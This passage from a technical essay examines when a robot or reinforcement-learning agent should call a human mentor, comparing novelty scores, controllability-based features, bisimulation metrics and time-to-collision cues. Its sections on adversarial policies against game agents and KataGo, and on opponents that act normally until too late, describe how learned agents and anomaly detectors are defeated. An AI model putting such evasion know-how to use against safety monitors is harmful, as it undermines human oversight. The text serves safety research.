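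A prompt answer can also be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a helper. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it does not protect against the mentor's mistakes.

### Acting before the answer arrives

Motional's vehicles first make a safe manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, and then ask for help. Doing the same in the vehicle example would give the mentor more time. If the robot starts braking as soon as it sees the oncoming vehicle and slows by 5 metres per second every second, it stops after 2 seconds and 10 metres. The oncoming vehicle then reaches it after 7 seconds instead of 5. If pulling onto the verge still takes 1.5 seconds, the help deadline moves from 1.5 to 3.5 seconds after first sight.

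At the new deadline the vehicle is 70 metres away and covers less than 5% of the image area it will cover at 15 metres, so the raw-image score would still trigger a query too late. The robot must also detect the vehicle to start braking, and a controllability-based score may not register it. The early stop therefore helps only if something else triggers it, such as a system that predicts contact.

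Stopping can also be unsafe. A robot that stops in the vehicle's path or under a falling load still has to get out of the way. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) examines incidents in which failing automated vehicles needed outside intervention. In many of them, emergency crews had to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand, which took time away from more urgent work.

Moving can also be the wrong choice. Koopman describes a Cruise robotaxi that sent a crash alert to its remote centre, then began to pull over without waiting for a response, with a pedestrian trapped underneath. The safe action was to stay still, whereas a robot facing an oncoming vehicle has to move. A designer can prepare both actions in advance, but the robot can choose correctly only if its sensors and features distinguish the two situations.

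## An unfamiliar adversary that reacts to the agent

A pursuer or a game opponent responds to the agent's actions, unlike an oncoming vehicle whose driver ignores the agent. Those actions therefore partly control the adversary, so training features on them can lead the features to include it. This effect often disappears over a single step, because an opponent needs time to notice a move and respond.

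In the one-step derivation, the vehicle dropped out because the probability of its next position, Tₑ(e′ | e), did not depend on the action. If a pursuer's next position also depends on where the agent stands at the start of the step, the probability becomes Tₑ(e′ | e, c). This still does not depend on the action, so it cancels in the same way. It would stay in the formula only if the pursuer responded to the agent's action within the same step.

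### A pursuer that reacts one step late

A robot and a pursuer start in column 5 of a grid, several rows apart. At every step the robot moves one column left or right at random. The pursuer comes one row closer and moves one column towards the column where the robot stood at the start of the step, or keeps its own column if the two already match. After one step the pursuer is therefore still in column 5, whichever way the robot went. After two steps the positions are:

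| Robot's two moves | Robot's column | Pursuer's column |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 3 | 4 |
| Left, right | 5 | 4 |
| Right, left | 5 | 6 |
| Right, right | 7 | 6 |

A one-step inverse model can predict every action from the robot's column alone. It can reach zero loss without any information about the pursuer, so its features can leave the pursuer out.

Now suppose the model has to infer the robot's first move from the situations at the start and after two steps. Half the time the robot is back in column 5, where its position leaves both first moves equally likely, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The average loss over all cases is 0.35 nats. The model can always infer the first move from the pursuer's column, so including that column reduces the loss to zero. By comparison, representing a vehicle that touches the robot once in 10,000 transitions reduced the loss by less than 0.001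 nats.

The gain depends on the pursuer responding differently to different moves by the robot. A pursuer that starts ten columns to the right moves left whichever way the robot goes, so the robot's first move can't be inferred from the pursuer's position. The training signal is therefore weakest when the pursuer is far away and the robot would still have time to call the mentor.

### Two states with no common predecessor

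Efroni and colleagues proved that one-step inverse models have this weakness in general. If no single state can lead in one step to both of two later states, the model can merge those two states without losing accuracy, because it compares each state only with its own predecessors. In the grid, when the robot is in column 5, the pursuer may be in column 4 or column 6, and no single state can lead to both arrangements in one step.

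The counterexample has a fixed starting state and no randomness. The inverse model has to separate the states the agent can reach in one step, but it may merge two states that are two steps away. An agent that explores with these features looks for only one route to the merged state, so it reaches one of the two states and never visits the other.

Their remedy, Predictive Path Elimination, trains a classifier to identify the whole sequence of actions that led to an observation. If the classifier cannot distinguish two sequences, they end in the same controllable state, and the method keeps only one of them. It then extends the remaining sequences by one action and repeats the process.

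With high probability, this produces a set of action sequences that reach every controllable state almost as reliably as any policy could. The number of practice episodes needed grows with the number of controllable states, actions and time steps, but not with the size of the uncontrollable part. The guarantee requires a finite number of controllable states, observations that fully reveal the state, and a classifier able to represent the ideal answer. The starting state and the effects of actions must also be nearly deterministic.

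That last condition is strict, and few real opponents meet it. With 100 controllable states and episodes of 20 steps, the permitted deviation is 1/8,000, so a pursuer could depart from its usual response only about once in 16,000 moves.

Efroni and colleagues tested the method on a simulated combination lock with ten possible actions at each step. The method solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. An algorithm that used a one-step inverse model did not solve even the shortest lock within 500,000 episodes.

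### Predicting the first action

The inverse model of Lamb and colleagues has an easier task, because it predicts only the first action of the sequence. For two observations k steps apart, its loss is

−log P(aₜ | φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊ₖ); k)

where training draws k at random between 1 and a maximum K. In the grid, K = 1 misses the pursuer and K = 2 includes it. A robot that chooses ten actions a second and faces a pursuer with a reaction time of one second would need a K of at least 11.

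Lamb and colleagues proved that predicting the first action is enough to recover the full controllable state. They assumed that the agent can get from any controllable state to any other within D steps, and concluded that K needs to be no larger than D. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) disproved this conclusion in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* with a four-state example in which D is 3, but two of the states reveal different first actions only after four steps. They also proved that K = 2D² + D, which is 210 when D is 10, is enough if states don't recur in a fixed rhythm. In some environments K has to be at least roughly D²/2.

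If the agent can return to a state only after certain numbers of steps, such as even numbers, no K may be large enough. Levine and colleagues fix this by adding a forward dynamics model that also trains the encoder. In a maze with this property, the original method learned a usable encoder in 1 of 20 training runs, and the corrected method did so in 19. They describe the failures as edge cases because K = D is enough whenever some controllable state can remain unchanged for a step. That condition may not hold during a chase, because the pursuer keeps moving even if the robot stands still.

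Existing controllability-based scores do not get this benefit. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module and *Never Give Up* both train on consecutive observations, which corresponds to K = 1. Ivashkov and colleagues also use a one-step loss, with continuous states and no limit on the number of distinct outputs, and they state that they do not claim the multi-step guarantees for their model.

### What a longer window still leaves out

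With a longer window, the features still omit objects that don't react to the agent. The probability of such an object's position after k steps still doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so it cancels as before. Lamb and colleagues intended this. They trained an encoder on images of nine mazes, each with a separately controlled agent, using the actions of only one agent. The features captured that agent's position and discarded the other eight mazes.

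They also use the example of a divided freeway to criticise other training methods for representing every car on the far side. Those cars are harmless only because of the divider. If one broke through it for the first time, the robot would face an object its encoder had learned to leave out.

A vehicle in the robot's own lane is a partial exception. If the window is long enough to include a collision, the vehicle affects where the robot ends up, and information about it before the collision helps the model infer the first action. In the earlier vehicle example, contact came 3.5 seconds after the help deadline. At ten actions a second, a window starting at the deadline would include the crash only if K were at least 35. The training data would also have to contain such crashes.

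### Opponents that look unfamiliar

Whether an opponent raises a novelty score also depends on what is new about the opponent. A strange posture can make a single observation unusual, and features that describe the whole scene may capture the posture.

Experiments with simulated robots support this. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to defeat fixed victim agents, which had learned by playing against copies of one another. The adversaries needed less than 3% of the victims' training time. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of the games, while a normal blocker won 47%. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games against the same adversary, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner observed rather than by physically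 blocking it.

Gleave and colleagues then examined the victims' own features. They recorded the 128 outputs of the two hidden layers in each victim's policy network and fitted a probability model to the outputs recorded against one normal opponent. Under this model, the outputs recorded against the adversary were the least likely, and those recorded against an opponent making random movements were only slightly more likely.

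The victims' features therefore reflected the unfamiliar opponent, even though the victims lost. This is evidence against a general claim that learned features do not represent other agents. It does not show that a controllability-based score would have detected the adversary, because these networks were trained to win and received the opponent's joint positions as input.

The same measurement would also have been an unreliable alarm. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, normal opponents that the probability model had not been fitted to looked as unlikely as the random opponent, so the alarm would have sounded for them too. The random opponent was mostly harmless, winning less than 1% of games in sumo and in the blocking game, although it did much better in a penalty shootout. Randomness can do more damage within a team. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement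 Learning* (2025) reports that a single randomly acting member of a cooperative team could severely raise the team's failure rate.

The likelihoods also combine 20,000 time steps of play, so they don't show how early in a game the features became unusual. Without that timing, we can't tell whether an agent could have asked a mentor before its help deadline.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) applies a related measurement to systems of several cooperating agents. The method flags an agent as possibly compromised when its internal activations lie far from the average of normal activations. This requires access to the suspect agent's network, and a robot would not have that access to a hostile pursuer.

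An adversary doesn't have to look strange. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* that the kind of opponent Gleave and colleagues trained can be detected from still images alone. But they prove that an opponent kept close enough to normal play changes the distribution of situations only slightly.

### A late alarm in Go

In the board game Go, every position consists of the same black and white stones, and an adversary can only make legal moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a program playing at superhuman strength. The adversaries, which lost to human amateurs, beat KataGo by exploiting its misjudgement of large ring-shaped groups of stones.

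KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often did not indicate a loss until one move before the adversary captured the group. A program that called a mentor when its estimated chance of winning fell would usually have called too late.

Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. Clear differences appeared in only a few channels of a late layer. Such a small difference might hardly affect a novelty score that weighted all features equally. The researchers did not compute novelty scores, though, so the positions might still have counted as unfamiliar for other reasons.

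Further training did not remove the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences, and new adversaries defeated all of them. After nine rounds of training against successive adversaries, one network still lost 81% of its games to a new adversary trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the network. Most successful attacks were variations on the ring pattern, which human players can easily learn to counter. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks do not represent ring shapes as a feature, despite many training examples in which the ring decided the game. These networks were trained to win, so learned features can miss a decisive pattern even when nothing restricts them to what the agent controls.

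### Ordinary frames, unfamiliar behaviour

Suppose the grid robot's features include the pursuer's position. A new pursuer looks the same as the old one, but it steps away from the robot's last column, whereas the old one stepped towards it. The robot moves left and then right, which leaves it in column 5 and the new pursuer in column 6. The old pursuer produced the same arrangement whenever the robot moved right and then left. The robot has therefore seen it many times, and the distance to the nearest stored situation is zero.

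Only the step between the two frames is new. The old pursuer never moved from column 5 to column 6 when the robot was in column 4. A memory of single situations, as in *Never Give Up*, cannot detect this. The forward dynamics model in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module could, because it would predict that the pursuer moves to column 4, not column 6. When the features include the opponent, the first score can therefore be low while the second is high.

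A strategy can also be new when each individual step is ordinary. For example, a pursuer that used to dodge left or right at random might start to alternate. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) tested a simple statistical version of this in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, using noise instead of an opponent. The amount of noise stayed the same, but at a random moment successive values became correlated.

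They measured detection by the probability that a detector scores an abnormal moment higher than a normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the simplest test, a detector based on one-step predictions scored 0.51 and 0.50 for two kinds of correlation. Their own detector, DEXTER, which examines ten steps at a time, scored 0.89 and 0.83. It did less well in some other tests, particularly when the noise affected a simulated robot arm's movement.

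Looking at a sequence takes time. With a threshold set to allow false alarms in 1% of normal episodes, DEXTER needed about 20 steps to detect one kind of correlation and 28 to detect the other. At ten steps a second, that is 2 to 2.8 seconds, longer than the 1.5 seconds the robot in the vehicle example had to ask for help. The one-step detector was faster on sudden, severe changes in a pole-balancing task, detecting them within three steps, whereas DEXTER took 50 or more. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

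Other work has found the same tension. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) notes that how far ahead a detector predicts affects which changes it can catch and how late it catches them. *DEEDEE* (2025) detects anomalies in sequences with much less computation by replacing DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two, but it still has to watch several steps. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly and still reports a trade-off with delay when the environment's dynamics change.

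Methods for opponents also rely on behaviour over time. In *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018), an opponent in a simple soccer game switched to an unknown strategy after 200 episodes, and the agent detected the change and learned a response. An agent that can lose only once has no episodes left to learn from after a loss. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) detects switches during play from the opponent's observed actions, but assumes the opponent switches among a fixed set of policies.

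*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) compares an opponent's behaviour with what an opponent of its presumed type would do. It argues that a deceiver must eventually depart from that type's typical behaviour, or it would gain nothing from the deception. But a pursuer could behave normally until it was close to the robot, so its first unusual move might come after the help deadline.

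## Features that keep what the agent cannot control, and what they cost

To make the features represent the oncoming vehicle, a designer can train the encoder on something other than the robot's own actions. Researchers have developed at least four alternatives, mostly to help agents explore or plan. Each can register the vehicle under some conditions, but each also has its own kinds of false alarms and missed hazards.

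### Features that predict the next features

In the fruit game, the encoder that kept track of the fruit had learned to make the next features predictable. Rakelly and colleagues trained it with a kind of multiple-choice test. A network receives the current features, the action and a batch of candidates for the next features, and has to give the true candidate the highest score. This approximately maximises the information that the current features Z and the action A carry about the next features Z′:

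I(Z′; Z, A) = H(Z′) − H(Z′ | Z, A)

The first term measures how much the next features vary. The second measures how uncertain they remain once the current features and the action are known.

The first term makes this objective different from the forward loss in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, because an encoder can minimize that loss by holding every feature constant, whereas a constant feature scores zero here. Suppose a vehicle is in view throughout half of all drives and absent from the other half. A feature that records its presence has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the current features predict it perfectly, so it scores the full 0.69 nats. A feature that records the position of a leaf flipping at random between two positions has the same entropy but is completely unpredictable, so it scores ln 2 − ln 2 = 0 and the encoder can drop it.

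Rakelly and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that features which maximise this quantity are sufficient for every reward that depends on the state. "Sufficient" means that if the encoder gives two states the same features, then each action has the same long-run value in both, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. The proof has three steps:

1. An encoder that copied the whole state would achieve the highest possible score, because processing a state can lose information but never add any. Features that match this score must therefore reveal as much about the next state as the whole state does.
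2. The action affects future rewards only through the states that follow. Features that lose nothing about the next state therefore lose nothing about the sum of future rewards.
3. If two states share the same features, each action must lead to the same distribution of future rewards in both. An action's value is the average of that distribution, so the values are equal too.

Continuing to drive has a very different value on a clear road than on a road with an oncoming vehicle. Features that don't distinguish the two roads therefore can't maximize the objective, even three seconds before the crash, when the rewards are still the same. If the encoder receives several frames together, the objective also favors encoding the closing speed, which helps predict where the vehicle will be next.

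The guarantee assumes that the training data cover every state and that the networks can model the probabilities exactly, so it does not apply to a load that never fell during training. Rakelly and colleagues also note an exception for rewards that depend directly on the action. If something in the scene changes at random at every step and determines which action is rewarded, the features may omit it because it never helps predict the next state. The coin-toss patch in the 2026 experiment was an example. The features are less likely to omit a vehicle for this reason, because it usually stays in view from one frame to the next.

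The drawback is that these features have to keep every predictable detail, whether or not it matters. They keep drifting clouds and lengthening shadows, for example, because both are predictable. A robot that learned a street in the morning might therefore find the same street far from every stored situation in the late afternoon, and call its mentor even though the road is empty. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no general method could keep less and still serve every possible reward. If they are right, a designer can shrink the features only by specifying in advance what matters.

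They also warn that a network with limited capacity might encode a complex moving background and leave out the fruit, although this did not happen with their bouncing circles. The risk is greatest for rare hazards. If a vehicle appears on only one drive in 1,000, recording its presence adds at most 0.008 nats to the network's score, while recording a cloud bank present on half of all drives adds 0.69. A network without room for both therefore scores better if it records the cloud and leaves out the vehicle.

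Even when the features retain information about the vehicle, it may hardly affect the distance between the two roads' features. Proposition 1 guarantees that these features differ, but not that they are far apart. The scoring step in Rakelly and colleagues' training multiplies the features by a learned matrix of weights, so it can amplify a faint trace of the vehicle, as a probe can.

### Features in two parts

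*CF-JEPA*, a world model that Byrd, Wright and Ha published in October 2026, keeps controllable and uncontrollable information in separate places. Its encoder produces 192 features, of which 128 form a controllable part zᶜ and 64 an uncontrollable part zᵘ. Four losses shape them:

- The forward loss penalises errors in predicting the next features. One network predicts the next zᶜ from the present zᶜ and the action, and another predicts the next zᵘ from the present zᵘ alone.
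- The inverse loss penalises errors in inferring the action from two successive values of zᶜ.
- The adversarial loss works the other way round. A network tries to infer the action from two successive values of zᵘ, and the encoder learns to make it fail.
- The last loss, called SIGReg, pushes the features towards a spread-out Gaussian distribution, so that the encoder can't give every image the same features.

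Training minimises a weighted sum:

L = L_fwd + α·L_inv + L_adv + 0.09·L_SIGReg

where α is 3 or 10 depending on the task. Sensorimotor World Models have only the first two losses and apply them to all the features together.

Byrd and colleagues compared the two designs by adding coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent reached its goal.

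| Task | Rectangles | Sensorimotor World Model | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a thin arm | 0 | 66% | 61% |
| | 2 | 10% | 48% |
| Push-T | 0 | 83% | 78% |
| | 2 | 86% | 87% |
| | 64 | 27% | 57% |
| Walking between two rooms | 0 | 99% | 95% |
| | 2 | 98% | 95% |
| | 32 | 46% | 82% |
| Moving a cube | 0 | 84% | 81% |
| | 2 | 84% | 85% |
| | 128 | 73% | 70% |

Dividing the features lowers performance by a few percentage points on clean images. With two rectangles in view, it helps a lot only with the thin arm, which fills little of the picture, but with dozens it also helps in two of the other tasks. The cube task is an exception because its controller hardly depends on the current image. In a test with 16 rectangles where the robot arm did have to perceive its own joints, CF-JEPA brought the cube to within 2 centimetres of the goal in 35% of trials, compared with 22% for the Sensorimotor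 World Model.

These results measure how well the system ignores what it can't control. The system plans with zᶜ only, choosing actions that bring the predicted zᶜ close to the zᶜ of a goal image, so a vehicle recorded in zᵘ would have no effect on the plan. Byrd and colleagues placed the rectangles where they never covered the task. They write that the division cannot handle things that directly interfere with the task, such as an object blocking it from view, and that a person working next to the robot would require extending the model.

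A designer could compute a novelty score on zᵘ and use it to call the mentor. Byrd and colleagues computed no novelty score, so this is untested. The score would have its own threshold, and the robot's position and heading would not dilute the vehicle's effect on it. zᵘ is also well suited to encoding a vehicle at a steady speed, because the vehicle varies between images and the network can predict it without knowing the action. But clouds and sliding rectangles suit zᵘ for the same reasons, so the score would bring back many of the false alarms that action-trained features remove.

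The vehicle could also be missing from both zᵘ and zᶜ if the camera moves with the robot. When the robot steers left, the vehicle's outline shifts to the right in the image. If zᵘ recorded the outline's position, two successive values would reveal the steering, which the adversarial loss penalises. The inverse loss doesn't require zᶜ to include the vehicle either, because the steering can be inferred from kerbs and buildings when they are visible. The tests could not show whether this happens, because the rectangles moved the same way whatever the agent did.

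An earlier system kept other vehicles in its representation even though its camera was moving. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations*, trained a simulated car to drive along a highway with 30 other moving vehicles. Their model also has an action-dependent part and an action-free part, plus a third part for whatever stays still, and it has to reconstruct the camera image from all three. Leaving a vehicle out of all three makes the image wrong, so training favors keeping it. The other vehicles ended up mainly in the action-free part, and the mountains and trees, which shift in the image as the car moves, mainly in the action-dependent part.

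Pan and colleagues' model predicts the action-free part of the scene, including the other vehicles, several steps ahead, and the policy combines these predictions with the car's own state. After 500,000 steps, the average return was around 60, compared with about 25 for a rival method that counts information as useful only if it is both controllable and relevant to reward. Performance fell significantly when the researchers removed the predictions of the other vehicles' movements. This is good evidence that uncontrollable features help an agent drive, though the car had no mentor it could call.

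The division can also fail during training. In Pan and colleagues' first version, the action-dependent part sometimes captured everything that moved, and the action-free part learned almost nothing. A novelty score computed on the action-free part would then stay flat even as a vehicle approached. They reduced the problem by feeding the model hypothetical actions, then rewarding the action-dependent part for responding to them and penalising the action-free part for doing so. A designer using such a score would still have to check after every training run that the action-free part represented the vehicles.

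### Novelty of the whole image

Random network distillation avoids the choice of what to keep by scoring the image itself. With f for the fixed random network, called the target, and f̂ for the network that learns to predict its output, called the predictor, the score for an image x is

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used handwritten digits to test whether this error falls with familiarity. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit the predictor had seen, the smaller its error was on new examples of it.

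Burda and colleagues plotted this score over one episode of *Montezuma's Revenge* and matched many of its peaks to events on the screen. Eight of the labelled peaks were narrow escapes from an enemy, and others were lost lives. This is some evidence that an image score can rise in response to hazards the player doesn't control. But a peak at a narrow escape may come too late to be useful to a mentor, and the plot doesn't show how many dangerous moments produced no peak.

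The same sensitivity led the agent to keep interacting with dangerous objects once it had collected the rewards it could reliably reach. For example, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments keep earning a bonus because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. This is a nuisance for exploration, but a high score near the skull would be useful in an alarm because it would make the agent call for help.

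The main problem is irrelevant change. Burda and colleagues designed random network distillation to cope with random events, and it partly does. A model can't learn to predict the next frame of television static, but the target network's output for a given image is fixed, so the predictor can learn it. If the images never repeat, though, the predictor keeps receiving new ones, and its error can stay high.

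Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in the Random Disco Maze, the grid maze with flickering walls. Each episode takes place in a new maze of 21 by 21 cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time. Walking into a wall ends the episode. Each piece of wall can be one of five colours, so 100 pieces can appear in 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, combinations. The novelty bonus is the only reward.

The learning curves plot the share of the maze's positions that the agent visits during training. Only the agent with action-trained features learns to explore. The agents with random network distillation and an untrained embedding fail in the same way. Both learn to avoid the walls, because staying alive lets them keep collecting the bonus, but the changing colours give them no reason to go anywhere.

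The curves measure exploration, not alarms, but they suggest a problem for an agent that asks a mentor for help when its novelty score passes a threshold. If flickering walls keep the score high in a corridor the agent has just left, a threshold below that level would make the agent ask almost constantly, while one above it would miss any hazard that changes the image less than the walls do. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that even the small on-screen timer in *Pitfall!* is a spurious source of novelty, which may be one reason their single-policy agent averaged 15,200 points without random network distillation and 9,400 with it. However, the scores varied a lot between runs, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* random network distillation raised the average from 3,000 to 8,700.

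The method's input normalization gives partial protection. Before an image enters the networks, Burda and colleagues subtract each pixel's running average and divide by its running standard deviation. With a fixed camera, a pixel showing moving leaves has a large standard deviation, so its changes count for less, while a vehicle crossing a normally still patch of wall counts for more. A moving robot loses most of this benefit because nearly every pixel changes all the time.

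The blind spots depend on what the predictor was trained on. If it trains on everything the robot sees, a robot that has watched hundreds of vehicles pass in the other lane will find vehicles familiar, even though it has never asked what to do when one comes straight at it. Ilhan and colleagues avoided this by training the predictor only on states where the teacher had given advice. The novelty signal can also fade in general. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as a serious drawback, because the predictor eventually learns to imitate the target even on images it has not seen. Burda and colleagues had considered this objection and replied that ordinary training did not generalise that far in their test on digits, but that test is weak evidence that the signal would last in a robot that trains for months.

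Setting the threshold is also awkward because, as *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out, the score is a distance without a fixed scale, and how fast it falls with repeated visits depends on the details of training. Biré and colleagues, who used the score to decide when to call an expert, set their threshold at a multiple of the average score on the training data. In their racing game, control passed to the expert 368 times, against 2,785 and 3,437 times for two methods that compare the agent's actions with the expert's. For the simulated running robot, it passed 708 times, against 312 for one of those two methods.

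That trigger used 22 numbers describing the car, including seven distances to obstacles, so clouds and leaves could not raise the score. Biré and colleagues leave camera images to future work and expect irrelevant variation to be a problem there. They suggest learning a representation that filters it out as one solution. If a designer used an inverse dynamics model to learn that representation, the features could again omit an approaching vehicle.

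### Distance measured by reward

The remaining alternative ignores how situations look and compares what they lead to. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. A bisimulation metric turns this yes-or-no relation into a distance. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) gives the common version for an agent that follows a fixed policy π:

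d(s, u) = |R(s, π) − R(u, π)| + γ·W(P_s, P_u)

R(s, π) is the average immediate reward in state s under the policy, and γ is a discount factor below 1. P_s and P_u are the probabilities of the next states from s and u. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn P_s into P_u. Because d appears on both sides of the formula, a computer starts with d at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. To train an encoder, a designer picks pairs of states and adjusts their features until the distance between the features matches d.

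In this example, s is a clear road and u is the same road with a vehicle k steps from hitting the robot, which drives on in both. The only nonzero reward is a single −1 at the crash. At the crash, the immediate rewards differ by 1, so d is 1. One step earlier, the immediate rewards are equal and only the second term contributes to d, so d is γ. In general, d is γᵏ when the crash is k steps away.

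If the robot takes ten actions a second, the help deadline in the earlier vehicle example comes 35 steps before contact. With γ at 0.99, the distance is then 0.99³⁵, or about 70% of its value at the crash. With γ at 0.9, it would be only 2.5%. The distance doesn't depend on the vehicle's size in the image or on the robot's lack of control over it. Clouds and leaves add nothing to it, because they don't change reward now or later. For a hazard whose penalty the agent has learned, this distance is close to what an alarm needs.

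Now suppose that no vehicle ever hit the robot in training. The rewards are 0 on both roads at every step, so the first term is 0, the second term is 0, and d(s, u) = 0. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, quote a general bound from earlier work. In the notation used here, it is

largest distance ≤ (largest difference in reward) / (1 − γ)

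If the rewards never differ, every distance is zero and the encoder can merge all situations. If the rewards differ only for reasons unrelated to the vehicle, such as driving speed, the metric separates fast roads from slow ones but does not separate situations with the vehicle from those without it.

A competent policy can cause the same failure even if crashes are possible. The mentor pulls over when a vehicle comes and drives on when the road is clear. If pulling over carries no penalty, the rewards are 0 in both cases, and the metric for the mentor's policy assigns the two roads a distance of zero. The original definition avoids this because it compares the states under every action, including driving on in front of the vehicle. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* calls that version "pessimistic" because it takes bad actions into account. An alarm needs this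 pessimism, but the robot can learn the distance from experience only if it has data in which someone took the bad action.

Averaging over the policy's actions can hide other differences. If steering left lowers the reward in one state and steering right lowers it by the same amount in another, a policy that picks left and right equally often has the same average reward in both. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise find that the conventional metric cannot represent certain situations. They trace this to an imprecise definition of the reward difference, and their revised metric uses a measure on state-action pairs.

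In practice, a learned metric may also ignore less of the background than it should by definition. Pan and colleagues tested a bisimulation method on four simulated robots with videos playing behind them. It scored between 1 and 32 points, while their own divided model scored between 639 and 938. They used a different set-up from the bisimulation method's designers, so the comparison may be unfair to that method.

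Liang and colleagues recently turned the metric into a novelty score. They measure how far the current state is from an average of the states and rewards in a training batch, and the agent earns a bonus for moving further away. In seven simulated mazes without rewards, their agent covered more ground than any of the ten methods tested against it. In one maze it visited 87% of the map, compared with 54% for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and 42% for random network distillation. However, the agent received its coordinates directly in these mazes, so it didn't need an encoder to select which information to keep.

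In tasks with camera images, the distances can collapse to zero when rewards are rare. To prevent this, the method replaces the actual rewards in the formula with samples from a network that predicts rewards, and keeps the predicted spread above zero. The samples differ even when the rewards don't, so the distances stay above zero. This helps the encoder learn, and agents trained this way reached success rates of 87.9% and 98.4% on two difficult robot-arm tasks.

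Comparing rewards sampled from the network's predictions does not reveal a hazard that has never led to a penalty. If the network predicts the same average reward and the same spread σ for two states, their samples differ by 2σ/√π on average. With σ at 0.1, the average difference is about 0.11, whether the states are a clear road and a road with an oncoming vehicle or two clear roads.

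## Calling for help on predicted contact instead of novelty

A novelty score measures how unfamiliar a scene is, which can differ from how dangerous it is. Suppose a robot on a narrow street has met a thousand oncoming drivers who all pulled aside to let it pass, but the next driver is looking at a phone and won't pull aside. Until the point where the others pulled aside, the scene closely matches the robot's memory, so the novelty score stays low even if its features record every vehicle. A freshly painted house is harmless but may raise the score.

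In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car crossing a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The measure of unfamiliarity was how much several networks disagreed in predicting what comes next. This disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle, because the networks made similar wrong predictions. Similarly, *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that, for image classifiers, methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at detecting a classifier's mistakes.

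### Time to collision from a growing image

A robot could call for help when it predicts contact rather than when it detects novelty. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A robot with a single camera can estimate this ratio from the object's image, even though the camera doesn't measure distance or speed directly. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* credits this idea to the psychologist David Lee, who considered a driver following a car that suddenly brakes.

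Suppose an object of width W is at distance Z and approaches at speed v. If it is far away compared with its width, it covers an angle θ ≈ W/Z in the image, and this angle grows at the rate W·v/Z². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

τ = θ / (dθ/dt) = (W/Z) / (W·v/Z²) = Z/v

The width cancels, and the time to collision remains.

In the earlier vehicle example, a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view first shows the oncoming car as 11.5 pixels wide. One second later the car is 14.4 pixels wide, an increase of 2.9 pixels. Dividing 11.5 by 2.9 gives about 4, so contact is 4 seconds away. The robot can work this out without knowing that the car is 1.8 metres wide, 120 metres away and closing at 30 metres per second.

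The mentor needs 2 seconds to respond and the evasive action takes 1.5, so the robot should ask for help before the estimated time to contact falls below 3.5 seconds. This threshold works for a bicycle or a lorry at any steady speed, unlike a threshold on the raw-image score.

However, an error of half a pixel in the measured growth could change the estimate of 4 seconds to anything between 3.4 and 4.8. The car's image grows by only a quarter of a pixel in the first tenth of a second, so the robot has to keep watching, which uses up part of the 1.5 seconds it has to ask for help. Turning the camera also causes errors. *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots* (2026) notes that rotation moves the pixels in a way that mimics an approach. Its system estimates distances with a pretrained network and divides them by the speed along the camera's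 axis.

The ratio equals the time to collision only if the approach speed is constant, as *Can we use antipredator behavior theory to predict wildlife responses* notes in discussing how animals flee from vehicles. A falling load speeds up, so the ratio overestimates the time left. Half a second after a load breaks loose 20 metres above the robot, it is 18.8 metres away and falling at 4.9 metres per second. The ratio is then 3.8 seconds, but the load will land in 1.5 seconds. *Ball-Flight Viewing Duration and Estimates of Passing Height in Baseball* gives a formula for thrown balls that accounts for gravity, but it requires the ball's size.

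### States from which contact is unavoidable

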